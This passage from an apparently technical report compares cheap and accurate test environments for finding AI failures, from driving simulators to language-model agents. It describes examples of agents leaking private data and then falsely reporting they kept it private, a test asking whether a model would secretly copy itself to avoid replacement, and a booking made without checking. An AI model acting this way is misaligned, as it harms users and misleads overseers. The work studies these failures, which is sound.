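All these methods estimate the failure rate in the most accurate environment that the evaluator uses. Gorodetsky and colleagues state that they aim to reduce the variance of an estimate for the best available model, however far that model is from the truth. Multilevel methods can also reduce bias by adding a more accurate level, but only if such a level exists and the evaluator has the budget to run it.

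In the robot-arm trials and the tests on real roads, the accurate environment was the physical world. For an office agent, it is usually a copy of a company's system with simulated colleagues and customers, and any bias in that copy remains in the estimate.

This bias limits how much a better split can achieve. In the 3,200-unit example, where the failure rate in the copy is 2%, 100 accurate runs estimate that rate with a typical error of 1.4 percentage points. Adding cheap runs with a correlation of 0.9 reduces the error to 0.8 points. Against the deployment rate of 3%, the typical errors are 1.7 and 1.3 points. With ten times the budget, they would be 1.09 and 1.03 points, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the difference between the copy's failure rate and the deployment rate. At that point, the evaluator would do better to spend money on making the copy more accurate.

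## How should runs be divided between a cheap and an accurate environment when the aim is to find failures?

A cheap environment can be much less accurate and still be useful when the aim is to find failures rather than estimate a failure rate. The evaluator can rerun the scenario behind each failure it produces in the accurate environment and discard the failure if it does not recur. False failures therefore waste money but do not end up in the findings.

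In the earlier rare-failure example, the agent fails in 1% of scenarios. The cheap environment costs 1/32 as much per run and shows failures in 3% of scenarios, including four fifths of the true failures. Using it reduced the variance of the estimated failure rate by only 6%. If the evaluator instead uses the same 3,200 units to look for failures, about half the budget covers 1,630 cheap runs, which produce about 49 suspected failures, and the other half covers checking each of these once in the accurate environment. About 13 of the 49 are real. With the same budget, 100 accurate runs on random scenarios would find about one.

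Let w be the cost of a cheap run as a fraction of an accurate one, s the share of scenarios in which the cheap environment shows a failure, and r the share of real failures that it catches. If the true failure rate is p, the cost of each confirmed failure, measured in accurate runs, is

(w + s) / (r × p)

With accurate runs alone, finding a failure takes 1/p runs on average, so searching in the cheap environment first uses less of the budget whenever r is greater than w + s. In the example, r is 0.8, far above the 0.06 for w + s. In Sorokin and colleagues' braking test, an accurate run took only 1.8 times as long as a cheap one. On random scenarios, the cheap simulator would therefore have had to catch more than 56% of the real failures to be worth using, even if it produced no false ones.

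Because language-model agents behave differently from run to run, a single run in the accurate environment can miss a real failure. If an agent fails in half of its attempts at a scenario, one accurate run misses the failure half the time, and three runs all miss it one time in eight. Repeated runs use more of the budget per confirmed failure, but the evaluator needs them only for the few scenarios that the cheap environment flagged.

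### Failures that the cheap environment never suggests

In the example, the cheap environment misses a fifth of the agent's real failures, however many runs are done there. Finding each missed failure would take about 485 accurate runs, or 15,500 units, on scenarios that passed in the cheap environment. Finding a failure that the cheap environment flags takes about 245 units.

Random runs in the accurate environment would hardly do better, since they would take 16,000 units to find each hidden failure. An evaluator with 3,200 units therefore loses very little by searching in the cheap environment first, as long as nobody treats the resulting list of failures as complete. The evaluator loses more when the alternative is a guided search in the accurate environment. In the braking test, that kind of search confirmed more than four times as many failures as a guided search in the simpler simulator.

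### Searching cheaply and then transferring the result

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely route to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision with another aircraft. A separate program controls the environment and chooses a disturbance at each time step, such as a gust of wind or a turn by the other aircraft. The program learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries many sequences of disturbances and comes to favour those that earn a high reward:

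reward = Σ log p(disturbance) + (a bonus for a failure, or a penalty for how far the episode was from one)

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely route to a failure gets the highest score. A crash that requires three disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 10, scores −6.9. A crash that requires two disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, scores −13.8, so the search ranks the first higher. Without this term, the search would return many crashes of little use to a developer, because an oncoming car can always swerve into the agent's lane too late for any driver to react. Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for scenarios in which only the new one fails.

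Adaptive stress testing can need thousands of episodes, too many for a slow simulator. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) therefore run the search in a faster, less accurate simulator and transfer what they find to an accurate one. For the transfer they use the backward algorithm, which other researchers developed to learn a hard video game from a single demonstration.

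The search in the less accurate simulator finds a sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. The algorithm replays this sequence in the accurate simulator, stops ten steps before the end, and from there trains the program that chooses the disturbances. Once the program causes a failure, the algorithm moves the starting point back four steps and resumes training, until the program can cause a failure from the beginning. The program varies its choices during training, so it can find a failure in the accurate simulator that is similar but not identical to the original. If the algorithm moves the starting point back five times in a row without a failure, it rejects the original failure as false. Most rejections take little computation, because the first training episodes cover only the last few steps.

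Koren and colleagues tested this on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles an hour. They simplified the simulator in four ways and counted the simulation steps needed to find one collision. The last column shows how many times as much an accurate step must cost as a cheap one for the whole procedure to save money.

| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Accurate steps, accurate search only | Accurate steps after a cheap search | Cheap steps | Break-even cost ratio |
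|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 instead of 0.1 seconds | 44,800 | 19,760 | 25,600 | 1.0 |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 57,200 | 1.7 |
| No filter for noisy position readings | 44,800 | 18,600 | 112,000 | 4.3 |
| No laser-scanner perception | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 | 0.8 |

The largest saving came from the crudest simplification, in which the cheap simulator left out the laser scanner. The accurate search had to find disturbances to both the pedestrian and the scanner, whereas the transferred failure already contained a pedestrian movement that nearly caused a crash. The smaller savings depend on how much a cheap step costs relative to an accurate one. Without the position filter, the cheap search took so many steps that it would lower the total cost only if an accurate step cost over four times as much as a cheap one. Koren and colleagues give one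 figure for each search and no measure of variation between repeats, so small differences between the rows may be due to chance.

They also transferred a failure to DriveSim, a commercial simulator from the chip maker NVIDIA. This took about 265,000 steps in the cheap simulator, then 4,060 steps and ten hours in DriveSim. At that speed, the 45,000 steps that most of the accurate-only searches needed would take around 110 hours.

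The program that produces the disturbances can also keep what it learned in the cheap simulator instead of starting afresh. In three of the cases, this further reduced the number of steps needed in the accurate simulator, to as few as 2,750. In other experiments, though, the program found a failure only when it started afresh. Koren and colleagues suggest that the pretrained program may have settled on a narrow range of disturbances and stopped exploring. They recommend trying the pretrained program first and starting afresh if it finds no failure.

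They acknowledge that some failures in the accurate simulator may have no close counterpart in the cheap one, and that starting the search from failures in the cheap one makes these harder to find. They accept this when the aim is to give developers a likely and instructive failure, but warn that the same search could seriously underestimate the total probability of failure.

An evaluator of office agents could transfer failures in a similar way. Suppose an assistant in the cheap environment emails records to an outsider. The evaluator could load the conversation up to that email into the accurate environment, check whether the assistant still sends it, and then restart from earlier and earlier points. If the failure disappears once the accurate environment's tools supply the search results, the cheap environment's tools probably caused it.

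### Choosing the scenario and the environment together

Before every run, multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose which scenario to try and how accurately to simulate it, so it has no separate low-fidelity phase. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called MFBO-Drive, in which fidelity is the simulator's frame rate. The simulator updates the world 10, 20, 30 or 60 times per simulated second, and a run uses from one to six units of the budget, in proportion to the frame rate.

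Each step begins with a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the result of a scenario before anyone runs it. MFBO-Drive uses a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of past results. Its inputs are the frame rate and 461 numbers describing the road and the other vehicles. The forecast is the average of the trees' predictions, and the spread of those predictions is used as a measure of uncertainty.

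The search then adds each scenario's uncertainty to its predicted danger at the highest frame rate and picks the scenario with the largest sum. Suppose scenario A has a predicted danger of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while scenario B has 0.5 and 0.3. The sums are 0.7 and 0.8, so the search picks B, which has a slightly lower predicted danger but might turn out to be more dangerous. As results accumulate, the uncertainties shrink and the search concentrates on scenarios with a high predicted danger.

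Finally, the search picks the lowest frame rate that should give nearly the same answer. Suppose the surrogate predicts a danger of 0.38 for B at 10 frames per second, 0.47 at 20 and 0.50 at 60, and the permitted error is 0.05. The search runs B at 20 frames per second, because 0.47 is within 0.05 of 0.50. This uses two units instead of six. The search then adds the result to the data, the surrogate can be retrained, and the next step begins.

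In early trials, Osikowicz and colleagues found that the search relied too heavily on low-frame-rate runs. At first the surrogate is fitted to few accurate results, so it cannot predict where results differ between frame rates, and the search may settle on scenarios that are dangerous only at a low frame rate. They therefore made the search use the highest frame rate in a random 10% of steps, whatever the surrogate predicts.

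### How much did varying the frame rate save?

Osikowicz and colleagues first ran 1,000 random scenarios at all four frame rates. They scored the driving from 0 to 1, with lower scores for leaving the lane, failing to finish the route or hitting something. In 92.5% of scenarios, moving from one frame rate to the next changed the score by less than 0.05. A collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, so changing the frame rate probably neither caused nor prevented a crash in most of these scenarios.

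That agreement is between neighbouring frame rates, so three small changes could still add up to a difference of nearly 0.15 between the lowest and the highest. It also comes from random scenarios, whereas a search spends much of its time on dangerous ones, where a slight delay in braking may matter more. The researchers found no visible feature, such as the shape of the road, that distinguished the sensitive scenarios, so an evaluator could not have written a simple rule for when to use the accurate setting.

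To test the search method, MFBO-Drive, the researchers first ran 100,000 scenarios at the highest frame rate, so they knew which was worst. They then gave each search a budget of 600 units, enough for 100 accurate runs, and repeated it 50 times. They measured the gap between the worst scenario found so far and the worst in the whole set, averaged over the budget. By this measure, MFBO-Drive was 16.8% more efficient than the same kind of search using only accurate runs, and 36.7% more efficient than random sampling.

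MFBO-Drive's advantage over the accurate-only search came early. After 100 budget units, enough for about 17 accurate runs, MFBO-Drive was ahead in 68% of pairwise comparisons. By 300 units it was ahead in 53%, which chance could easily explain, and the final results did not differ. Cheap runs helped the search find a dangerous region quickly, but an accurate-only search with a large enough budget caught up.

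The forced accurate runs made less difference than the early trials suggested. Without them, the search was slightly more cost-effective on average, but some searches became unstable, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Forcing half of all runs to be accurate lowered cost-effectiveness by 22%. Reserving a small share of runs for the accurate environment seems a sensible precaution, but the experiment does not show that 10% is the right amount.

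The measure also gives a search credit for finding one very bad scenario, but not for finding many different kinds of failure. It would therefore do little to help a developer who wants a list of faults to fix decide which search to use.

### Finding failures and estimating the rate together

Sinha and colleagues at Waymo, a self-driving car company, developed Bayesian adaptive multifidelity sampling (BAMS), which does both. They tested it on 44,911 short recordings of real traffic, each with 32 simulated continuations. They scored each recording by how close the simulated car came to a collision, and set the threshold so that 1% of recordings, about 450, counted as failures.

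BAMS also uses a surrogate model but chooses runs by a different rule. If the surrogate gives a recording a probability π of being a failure, the uncertainty about its verdict is π(1 − π). This is 0.25 when π is 50% and about 0.01 when π is 1%. BAMS averages the uncertainty over all recordings and picks the run expected to reduce that average most per unit of cost. The rule favours doubtful cases that resemble many other recordings, because one result then reduces the uncertainty about many verdicts.

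An accurate run used all 32 continuations of a recording. A cheap run used five chosen at random and counted as 5/32 of an accurate run. Each method had a budget equal to 50 accurate runs for training its surrogate. It then drew about 2,250 recordings for accurate runs, favouring those the surrogate predicted to be dangerous, and reweighted the results to estimate the failure rate. Recall is the share of all failures that the method found.

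| Method | Recall | Relative error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.05 | 37% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.10 | 21% |
| Surrogate, accurate runs chosen at random | 0.37 | 24% |
| Surrogate, accurate runs chosen by the rule | 0.39 | 10% |
| Surrogate, cheap and accurate runs chosen at random | 0.46 | 12% |
| BAMS | 0.51 | 9% |

Most of the improvement in recall came from using a surrogate, which raised recall from 0.05 to 0.37 even when its training runs were chosen at random. Adding cheap runs raised recall by another 0.09 to 0.12, and choosing runs by the rule added 0.02 to 0.05. For the failure rate, the choice of runs mattered more. The full method estimated the rate barely more precisely than the version that used only accurate runs, so an evaluator interested only in the rate would have gained little from the cheap runs.

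Sinha and colleagues' comparison with random sampling exaggerates how much BAMS improves precision. They report that BAMS has about one-fifteenth the variance, but their baseline gave the recordings random weights. By the usual formula, a plain random sample of 2,250 recordings would have a relative error of about 21%, rather than the baseline's 37%, and about five times the variance of BAMS.

Estimating the rate also reduced the number of failures found, because an unbiased estimate required drawing some recordings that the surrogate rated as safe. Running the 2,250 recordings that the surrogate ranked as most dangerous would have raised recall from 0.51 to about 0.80. An evaluator who needs only a list of failures, and not a rate, should therefore run the top-ranked recordings.

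The cheap level in this test is less accurate only because it is noisier. Five continuations drawn at random from the 32 can miss a failure by chance, but they do not systematically leave out any particular cause of failure. The result is good evidence for testing many scenarios briefly before testing a few thoroughly. It is weak evidence about environments with simplified physics or imitated tools, because repeating runs does not remove the errors those simplifications introduce.

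### Cheap environments with systematic errors

Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, tested small control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Their surrogate links the two simulators by an equation:

accurate result = η × cheap result + gap

The constant η rescales the cheap results, and the gap can vary from scenario to scenario. If the cheap simulator makes high-speed scenarios look too safe, for example, the surrogate can correct for this with a few accurate runs, but only in regions where it has those runs.

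Their cheap simulator was the accurate one with added noise or rounded values, and they assumed it cost a fifth as much. The search used 10% to 24% fewer accurate runs than a search of the same length that used only the accurate simulator. These gains are modest, since moving 20% of runs to a simulator that costs a fifth as much saves 16% of the budget.

A later study by the same group, *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, is a harder test because its low-fidelity simulators differ systematically from the accurate ones. One omits the wind on a landing spacecraft, and another makes the drivers at a roundabout more cautious. After discarding false failures, the researchers found that a search combining two or three levels of fidelity needed less computation per confirmed failure than an accurate-only search in all five tasks. The reduction ranged from 3% in one version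 of a motorway-merging task to 70% at the roundabout.

But in four of the five tasks, the accurate-only search found more real failures for the same number of runs. The combined search did better per unit of cost only because most of its runs were cheap. Evaluators limited mainly by the time it takes to write and review scenarios might still prefer accurate runs. Adding a third, intermediate simulator helped in only some tasks. In the spacecraft task, it was too similar to the cheapest simulator to add much information.

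A surrogate can also correct systematic errors when the aim is to estimate a rate. In *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, Gong, Feng and Pan (2022) estimated how often an automated car gets too close to a vehicle that cuts in ahead of it. They described each scenario with two numbers, the distance between the vehicles and the speed at which it changes. The accurate model calculated the car's motion every 0.2 seconds, and the less accurate ones used longer intervals.

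| Interval in the cheap model | Error of its own accident rate | Cost to estimate the true rate (accurate runs) |
|---|---|---|
| No cheap model | – | 82 |
| 0.5 seconds | −8% | 42 |
| 1 second | −19% | 38 |
| 2 seconds | −25% | 39 |
| 5 seconds | +217% | over 60 |

The last column gives the cost at which about 70% of repeated estimates were within 10% of the true rate. Three of the cheap models halved this cost, even though the least accurate of them understated the rate by a quarter. The crudest model produced accidents in a region of scenarios where the accurate one produced none. The 200 cheap runs at the start therefore made the surrogate wrong about that region, and the search used much of the remaining budget to correct it.

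The search adjusted its mix of runs when the interval rose from 2 to 5 seconds. Each cheap run then used 40% as much of the budget, but the search made only about four of them for each accurate run, down from eight. It also placed most of the accurate runs near the boundary between safe and unsafe scenarios, where a small error in the cheap model changes whether a scenario is judged safe.

Ordinary sampling would need about 67,000 accurate runs for the same precision, but a problem with two inputs and a smooth boundary is unusually favourable for a surrogate. Gong and colleagues calculate the failure rate from the surrogate itself, so the estimate will be too low if the surrogate misses an unsafe region.

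### Learning which details to simulate

The searches above choose among a few ready-made levels of fidelity. *SAVME* instead adjusts 16 settings of a commercial driving simulator, such as shadows, the camera's viewing distance and the number of updates per second, while it learns which scenarios make the car fail. During training, every scenario runs in both the accurate simulator and the adjusted one. For each value of each setting, the program counts how often both runs gave the same verdict within the time limit, and it favors the values that led to agreement more often.

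After 500 such pairs, the best version found failures 18 times as fast as random scenarios did in the accurate simulator. Its learned scenarios produced failures in 74% of runs instead of 17%, a factor of about 4.4, and each run took a quarter of the time. A well-guided search could have achieved much of the increase in failure rate using only the accurate simulator.

The training looks unstable. Versions with tighter and looser time limits ran at almost the same speed as the best one but produced failures in only 29% and 41% of runs. Only 3 of the 16 settings were the same in all three versions, including updating the world twice a second instead of ten times. Either most of the settings hardly matter for this car, or 500 pairs are too few to show which ones matter. Starting from the learned settings still increased the number of failures found in two new types of scenario by 50% to 100%.

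### When the accurate environment is also a simulator

The accurate environment in all these comparisons is a simulator, and the researchers treat its results as correct. They show that a search can find an accurate simulator's failures for less money, but none of them tried to reproduce those failures on a real vehicle. Stocco and colleagues' model car failed on a real track in 25 of the 86 tests it had passed in simulation, so a search that used only the simulator would have missed those 25 failures.

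The cheap and accurate levels are also often versions of the same program, as with MFBO-Drive's frame rates and the time intervals in the accident-rate study. Such versions share most of their assumptions, so they probably agree with each other more often than imitated office tools would agree with a company's real system. Compared with an equally well-guided search that uses only accurate runs, which is the fairest comparison, the saving ranges from nothing at the end of MFBO-Drive's budget to a 70% lower cost per failure at the roundabout.

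Choosing the scenario and the environment together also requires a numerical description of each scenario and, usually, a graded measure of danger. Sinha and colleagues list the need for such a measure among the limitations of BAMS. A car's distance from a collision is easy to calculate, but it may be hard to tell how close an office assistant came to leaking a file. Searching in the cheap environment and then checking suspected failures in the accurate one requires only a pass-or-fail result from each, so it is easier to apply to language-model agents. The evaluator should reserve some runs in the accurate environment for scenarios the agent passed in the cheap one, choosing scenarios that depend on features the cheap environment simplifies, such as error messages or old stored files.

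## What do cheap environments get wrong in tests of language-model agents?

The five main kinds of test environment for language-model agents, from cheapest to most expensive to set up, are questionnaires, tools imitated by a language model, mock services written in code, full sandboxes that run real software, and limited trials in live systems. The table compares how well each reproduces four things that an agent encounters in real work. Stored state means the files, records and settings that an agent can change. Side effects are consequences beyond the tool's reply, such as the notice that goes out when someone edits a shared calendar.

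| Environment | Stored state | Error messages | Delays | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | None | None | None | None |
| Imitated tools | Only what the conversation mentions | Plausible, sometimes invented | None that match the real tool | Described but not carried out |
| Coded mock service | Exact, for the fields in the code | As good as the programmer's knowledge | Only if programmed | Only if programmed |
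| Full sandbox | Real software, usually invented data | Real | Shorter than under normal load | Real, inside the sandbox |
| Live trial | Real | Real | Real | Real, and sometimes irreversible |

As in the driving simulators, failures that depend on a missing feature can't occur in the test. If a mock service always replies at once, testers will never see an agent pay an invoice twice because the first reply was slow.

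A questionnaire describes a situation and asks the model what it would do, often with a few answers to choose from. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers poorly predict how an agent built on the same model will behave. In their example, the questionnaire states that a retrained version will replace the model tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would find that news in one email among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and a list of files. It would act through a series of commands, each of which might look harmless, and it could adjust its plan after every result. The software around the model would also give it a memory and prompt it to plan.

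Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents. They call the evidence preliminary. A questionnaire is still a cheap way to test whether a model knows that salary data is confidential, but it can't show whether the model will protect that data forty steps into a task.

### Tools imitated by a language model

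Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced imitated tools with ToolEmu in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023). The agent issues its tool calls as usual, but no tool runs. Instead, a second language model reads the tool's description, the episode so far and the new call, then writes a reply that a real tool might give. An evaluator can therefore test an agent with a banking tool without implementing the tool. Another model then reads the transcript and judges whether the agent behaved safely.

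The second model can also make the situation more dangerous. *SafeAgent* (2025), which imitates tools in a similar way, has an adversarial version that receives a description of the risk under test. If the agent opens a file called manuscript.txt, the adversarial version has to fill it with private material. This helps find failures but distorts estimates of how often they occur.

Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu flagged to be realistic. Ruan and colleagues also tried to reproduce seven failures in a real sandbox, and six recurred. This sample is so small that the result is consistent with a true share anywhere from 42% to nearly 100%. Both checks began with failures that ToolEmu had flagged, so neither measures how many real failures go undetected with imitated tools.

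When the goal is to find failures, testers can rerun flagged cases in a better environment to remove the roughly three in ten that are false. Errors in the cheap environment do more harm when the goal is to estimate a failure rate. By the earlier rule for rare failures, the correlation between results in the imitated and real environments would be about 0.74 if imitated tools catch 80% of real failures, but only 0.45 if they catch 30%. If a cheap run costs 1/32 as much as an accurate one, the best split of the budget would reduce the estimate's variance by 36% in the first case and 6% in the second.

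Set-up takes 15 minutes for the imitated tools and eight hours for the sandbox, which is also a ratio of 1 to 32, but that ratio does not apply to each episode. Once a coded tool exists, calling it costs almost nothing, whereas every call to an imitated tool requires running a language model. Imitated tools are therefore most economical for testing many different scenarios with few repeats of each.

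### Convincing replies and wrong records

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that, with enough help, a language model can write tool replies that another model can hardly tell from real ones. But a convincing reply can still be wrong about what the tool call did.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured this in *EnvSimBench* with 400 tool calls from 167 coded environments. They gave each of seven leading models the complete stored state, the call and the tool's code, and asked it to predict the reply and every change to the state. They then ran the code to check whether the prediction matched exactly. This is easier than imitating a tool in ToolEmu, where the model has no code and has to infer the state from the conversation.

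When a call changed nothing, the models predicted the resulting state correctly 99% to 100% of the time. When a call changed something, they were right only 10% to 23% of the time. With reasoning mode on, that range was 19% to 25%. In a larger follow-up, accuracy was 53% to 81% for calls that changed one field, 22% to 39% for two fields, and 1% to 6% for five.

The error was often not visible in the reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the correct reply to 76% of the state-changing calls but got the new state right for only 23%. Some models also gave false reasons for rejecting a valid call to add three wildlife sightings to a database. One model rejected the sightings as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart, and three other models rejected valid latitudes.

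An imitated tool can hide a safety failure by rejecting a request for an invented reason. For example, an office agent might try to share a payroll folder with a client, and the tool might reject the request because of a company rule that does not exist. The agent gives up and the episode ends without a leak, but the real system would have given the client access.

Exact matching understates how well the models would do in many safety tests. It counts a wrong timestamp as an error even when the value comes from a clock the model cannot see, and the exact time of an entry seldom affects whether an agent leaks data. But each prediction in the test started from a correct state, whereas errors accumulate in a real episode. GPT-5.4 was right about 65% of single-field changes in the follow-up. If errors were independent, it would get five such changes in a row right about 12% of the time. Imitated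 tools therefore suit short episodes in which the agent mostly reads, but not tests where the danger depends on what the agent changed earlier, such as who has access to a folder.

### Mock services written in code

A program reliably keeps track of its own records, so the accuracy of a mock service depends mainly on whether its code follows the real service's rules. *MCP-Persona* derived the rules for its mock version of the workplace application Lark from calls to the real one. Annotators wrote valid calls, and a language model altered them to make them invalid, for example by omitting a required field or exceeding a numerical limit. The researchers sent both kinds to the live service and recorded its responses, and a language model then wrote code to reproduce those responses.

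They then used the 50 recorded interactions, half successful and half failed, to compare these tools with ones built from documentation alone.

| Basis of the simulated tools | Successful calls reproduced | Failed calls reproduced | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded real calls | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |
| Documentation alone | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |

The tools built from documentation did little better than chance. They rejected 13 calls that Lark had accepted, which could hide an agent's failures, and accepted eight that Lark had rejected, which could create false failures. Recording real calls is worth the extra set-up cost if the evaluator has access to the service and will use the mock more than once.

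Even with 92% agreement on successful calls, errors can add up over a long episode. If errors were independent, ten valid calls in a row would all go through only 43% of the time. An agent can often recover from a wrong rejection by trying again, but it may then behave differently from how it would have in the real application. The comparison also covers only one application, and 50 interactions are too few to reveal rare errors.

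### Full sandboxes and live trials

A full sandbox runs real software on an isolated machine, so permissions and error messages come from the software itself. Agents also get stuck more easily in a full sandbox. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a benchmark with real tools, about 35% to 49% of tasks failed before the agent could do harm, usually because it could not navigate a website, log in or use a tool correctly. The models behaved unsafely in 49% to 73% of the tasks that got far enough for harm to be possible.

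A sandbox can therefore show a lower overall failure rate than a cheap environment even if the agent behaves unsafely more often in the sandbox episodes that reach the dangerous point. Suppose 40% of sandbox episodes break down early and the agent behaves unsafely in 60% of the rest. The overall rate is then 36%. In a mock service where every login works, all episodes might reach the dangerous point and the agent might behave unsafely in 45% of them. Evaluators should report both the share of episodes that reach that point and the failure rate among those that do, because a more capable model may get past the login page, and a low overall rate would then not show that it is safe.

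Early breakdowns also make useful evidence more expensive because, at the rates in *OpenAgentSafety*, only 51 to 65 of every 100 episodes test safety.

A live trial reproduces deployment conditions in full, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* points out that an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harms that the test is supposed to predict. Evaluators can limit the danger with dedicated accounts, read-only access or human approval of each action, but each precaution makes the trial less like deployment. For example, if a person has to approve every email, evaluators cannot see what the agent's mistakes would lead to without that approval step.

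### Simulated users

Many agent tests also need a user, usually simulated by a language model. Two studies in 2026 compared these simulated users with people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a program checks whether the agent left the database in the right state.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the same agent on 165 airline and retail tasks with 451 people and with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models simulated the user, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable model.

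The simulated users made the tasks easier by being cooperative and giving more of the necessary details at once. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. People were also more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. The agent did worse with four models trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty following the task instructions.

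Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and averaged the gaps between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users. The average gap ranged from 9.6 to 17.2 percentage points across twelve general-purpose models that simulated the users. Some of that is ordinary variation, because separate groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points. In a small trial on 50 tasks, instructing one model to behave more like real customers increased its gap from 18 to 29 points.

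*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty. The study set the levels by running each task five times with a simulated user, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design. The average with participants in the United States was similar, at 45.2%, but there were large errors in both directions at individual levels. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated user, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

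Part of the first gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that fails a task five times out of five will usually do somewhat better in a new set of runs, even with the same simulated user. This effect does not explain the drop from 60% to 39%, although only three tasks were at that level.

The errors also varied with the user's dialect. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average of 50% was almost exactly right for the first group and nearly 11 points too high for the second. Among participants aged 55 or over, the two groups differed by 19 points, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Correcting the simulated result by the average error for all users would make it wrong for both groups.

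A change in the simulated user can also be mistaken for a change in the agent. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer, the same agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. Evaluators who compare two agents should therefore use the same simulated user for both.

Both studies measured unfinished tasks rather than harmful actions, but the same differences could matter for safety, since an impatient or persistent customer may push an agent into breaking a rule. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that simulated users often applied security rules more strictly than real people do. It concludes that simulated users may be believable enough to suggest possible failures but are not reliable for estimating quantities.

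Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulated users and having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. If the evaluator chooses that set at random within each group of tasks, they can also compare each human conversation with a simulated one on the same task, treat the human one as accurate, and use the differences to correct the simulated failure rate.

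### Twelve scenarios or a thousand

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea chose realism over a larger number of tests when they studied whether agents leak data during ordinary work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 12 scenarios and three models. Each institute built its own environment and ran every model ten times per scenario, making 720 episodes in total. Singapore used mock or locally installed tools, while South Korea used live or locally installed ones, including a real Slack workspace.

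The researchers left irrelevant files and records in place so the agent had to decide what to open and what to share. In one scenario, the agent has to send a business partner a summary of their last meeting, and the notes include a private reminder to consider suing that partner. The researchers wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task, such as whether an email to the partner contained the reminder.

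This detail exposed failures that a simpler test could easily miss. One agent handling a refund reasoned that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, but included them in its message to the customer and then reported that it had kept them private. Another clicked a payment button and added two flights to a real Google calendar without ever checking whether the booking had gone through. The simulated users also made errors. One confirmed a flight booking that did not exist and made up a reservation number.

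Twelve scenarios are far too few to establish a low failure rate. In Singapore's environment, one model handled data safely in all 60 runs of Singapore's six scenarios. The upper limit on its failure rate is about 5% if the runs were independent, but 39% if repeated runs of a scenario always gave the same result.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* takes the opposite approach. Experts wrote seven scenarios for each of 16 kinds of failure, and a language model used them as examples to write 100 more of each kind. The researchers filtered these for quality and variety and kept 60 of each kind, which made 1,072 scenarios including the experts' own. They ran 12 models on each scenario with two versions of the instructions, for a total of 25,728 episodes.

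In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, the models behaved unsafely in 47.1% of episodes on average. The rate was above 60% for several kinds of failure, including being misled by false context and drifting away from the original goal. The institutes' 12 scenarios could not support a comparison between kinds of failure. But a simulated attacker pressures the agent throughout each *ForesightSafety-SAGE* episode, so 47.1% is not an estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary use. Episodes also end after at most four turns, while the flight-booking scenario in the institutes' test took about 60 model calls on average. With that limit, the agent that booked unconfirmed flights might not have got far enough to make that mistake.

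The generated scenarios also depend heavily on GPT-5.4, which expanded them, built the tools, played the attacker and served as the main judge. The researchers checked its verdicts against three other models and human reviewers, but those checks cannot reveal kinds of situations that GPT-5.4 never generates. An evaluator looking for failures could use such a generator to find suspicious scenarios, then rebuild the most serious ones in an environment like the institutes'.

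### The missing correlation

No published study seems to have run the same safety scenarios for language-model agents in both a cheap and an accurate environment and reported the correlation between the results. An evaluator needs that correlation to divide a budget. The institutes' test comes closest, because each institute ran all 12 scenarios. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent met every applicable safety criterion.

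| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's environment | South Korea's environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| Singapore's six | B | 100% | 98.3% |
| Singapore's six | C | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| South Korea's six | A | 46.4% | 40.0% |
| South Korea's six | B | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| South Korea's six | C | 36.5% | 38.0% |

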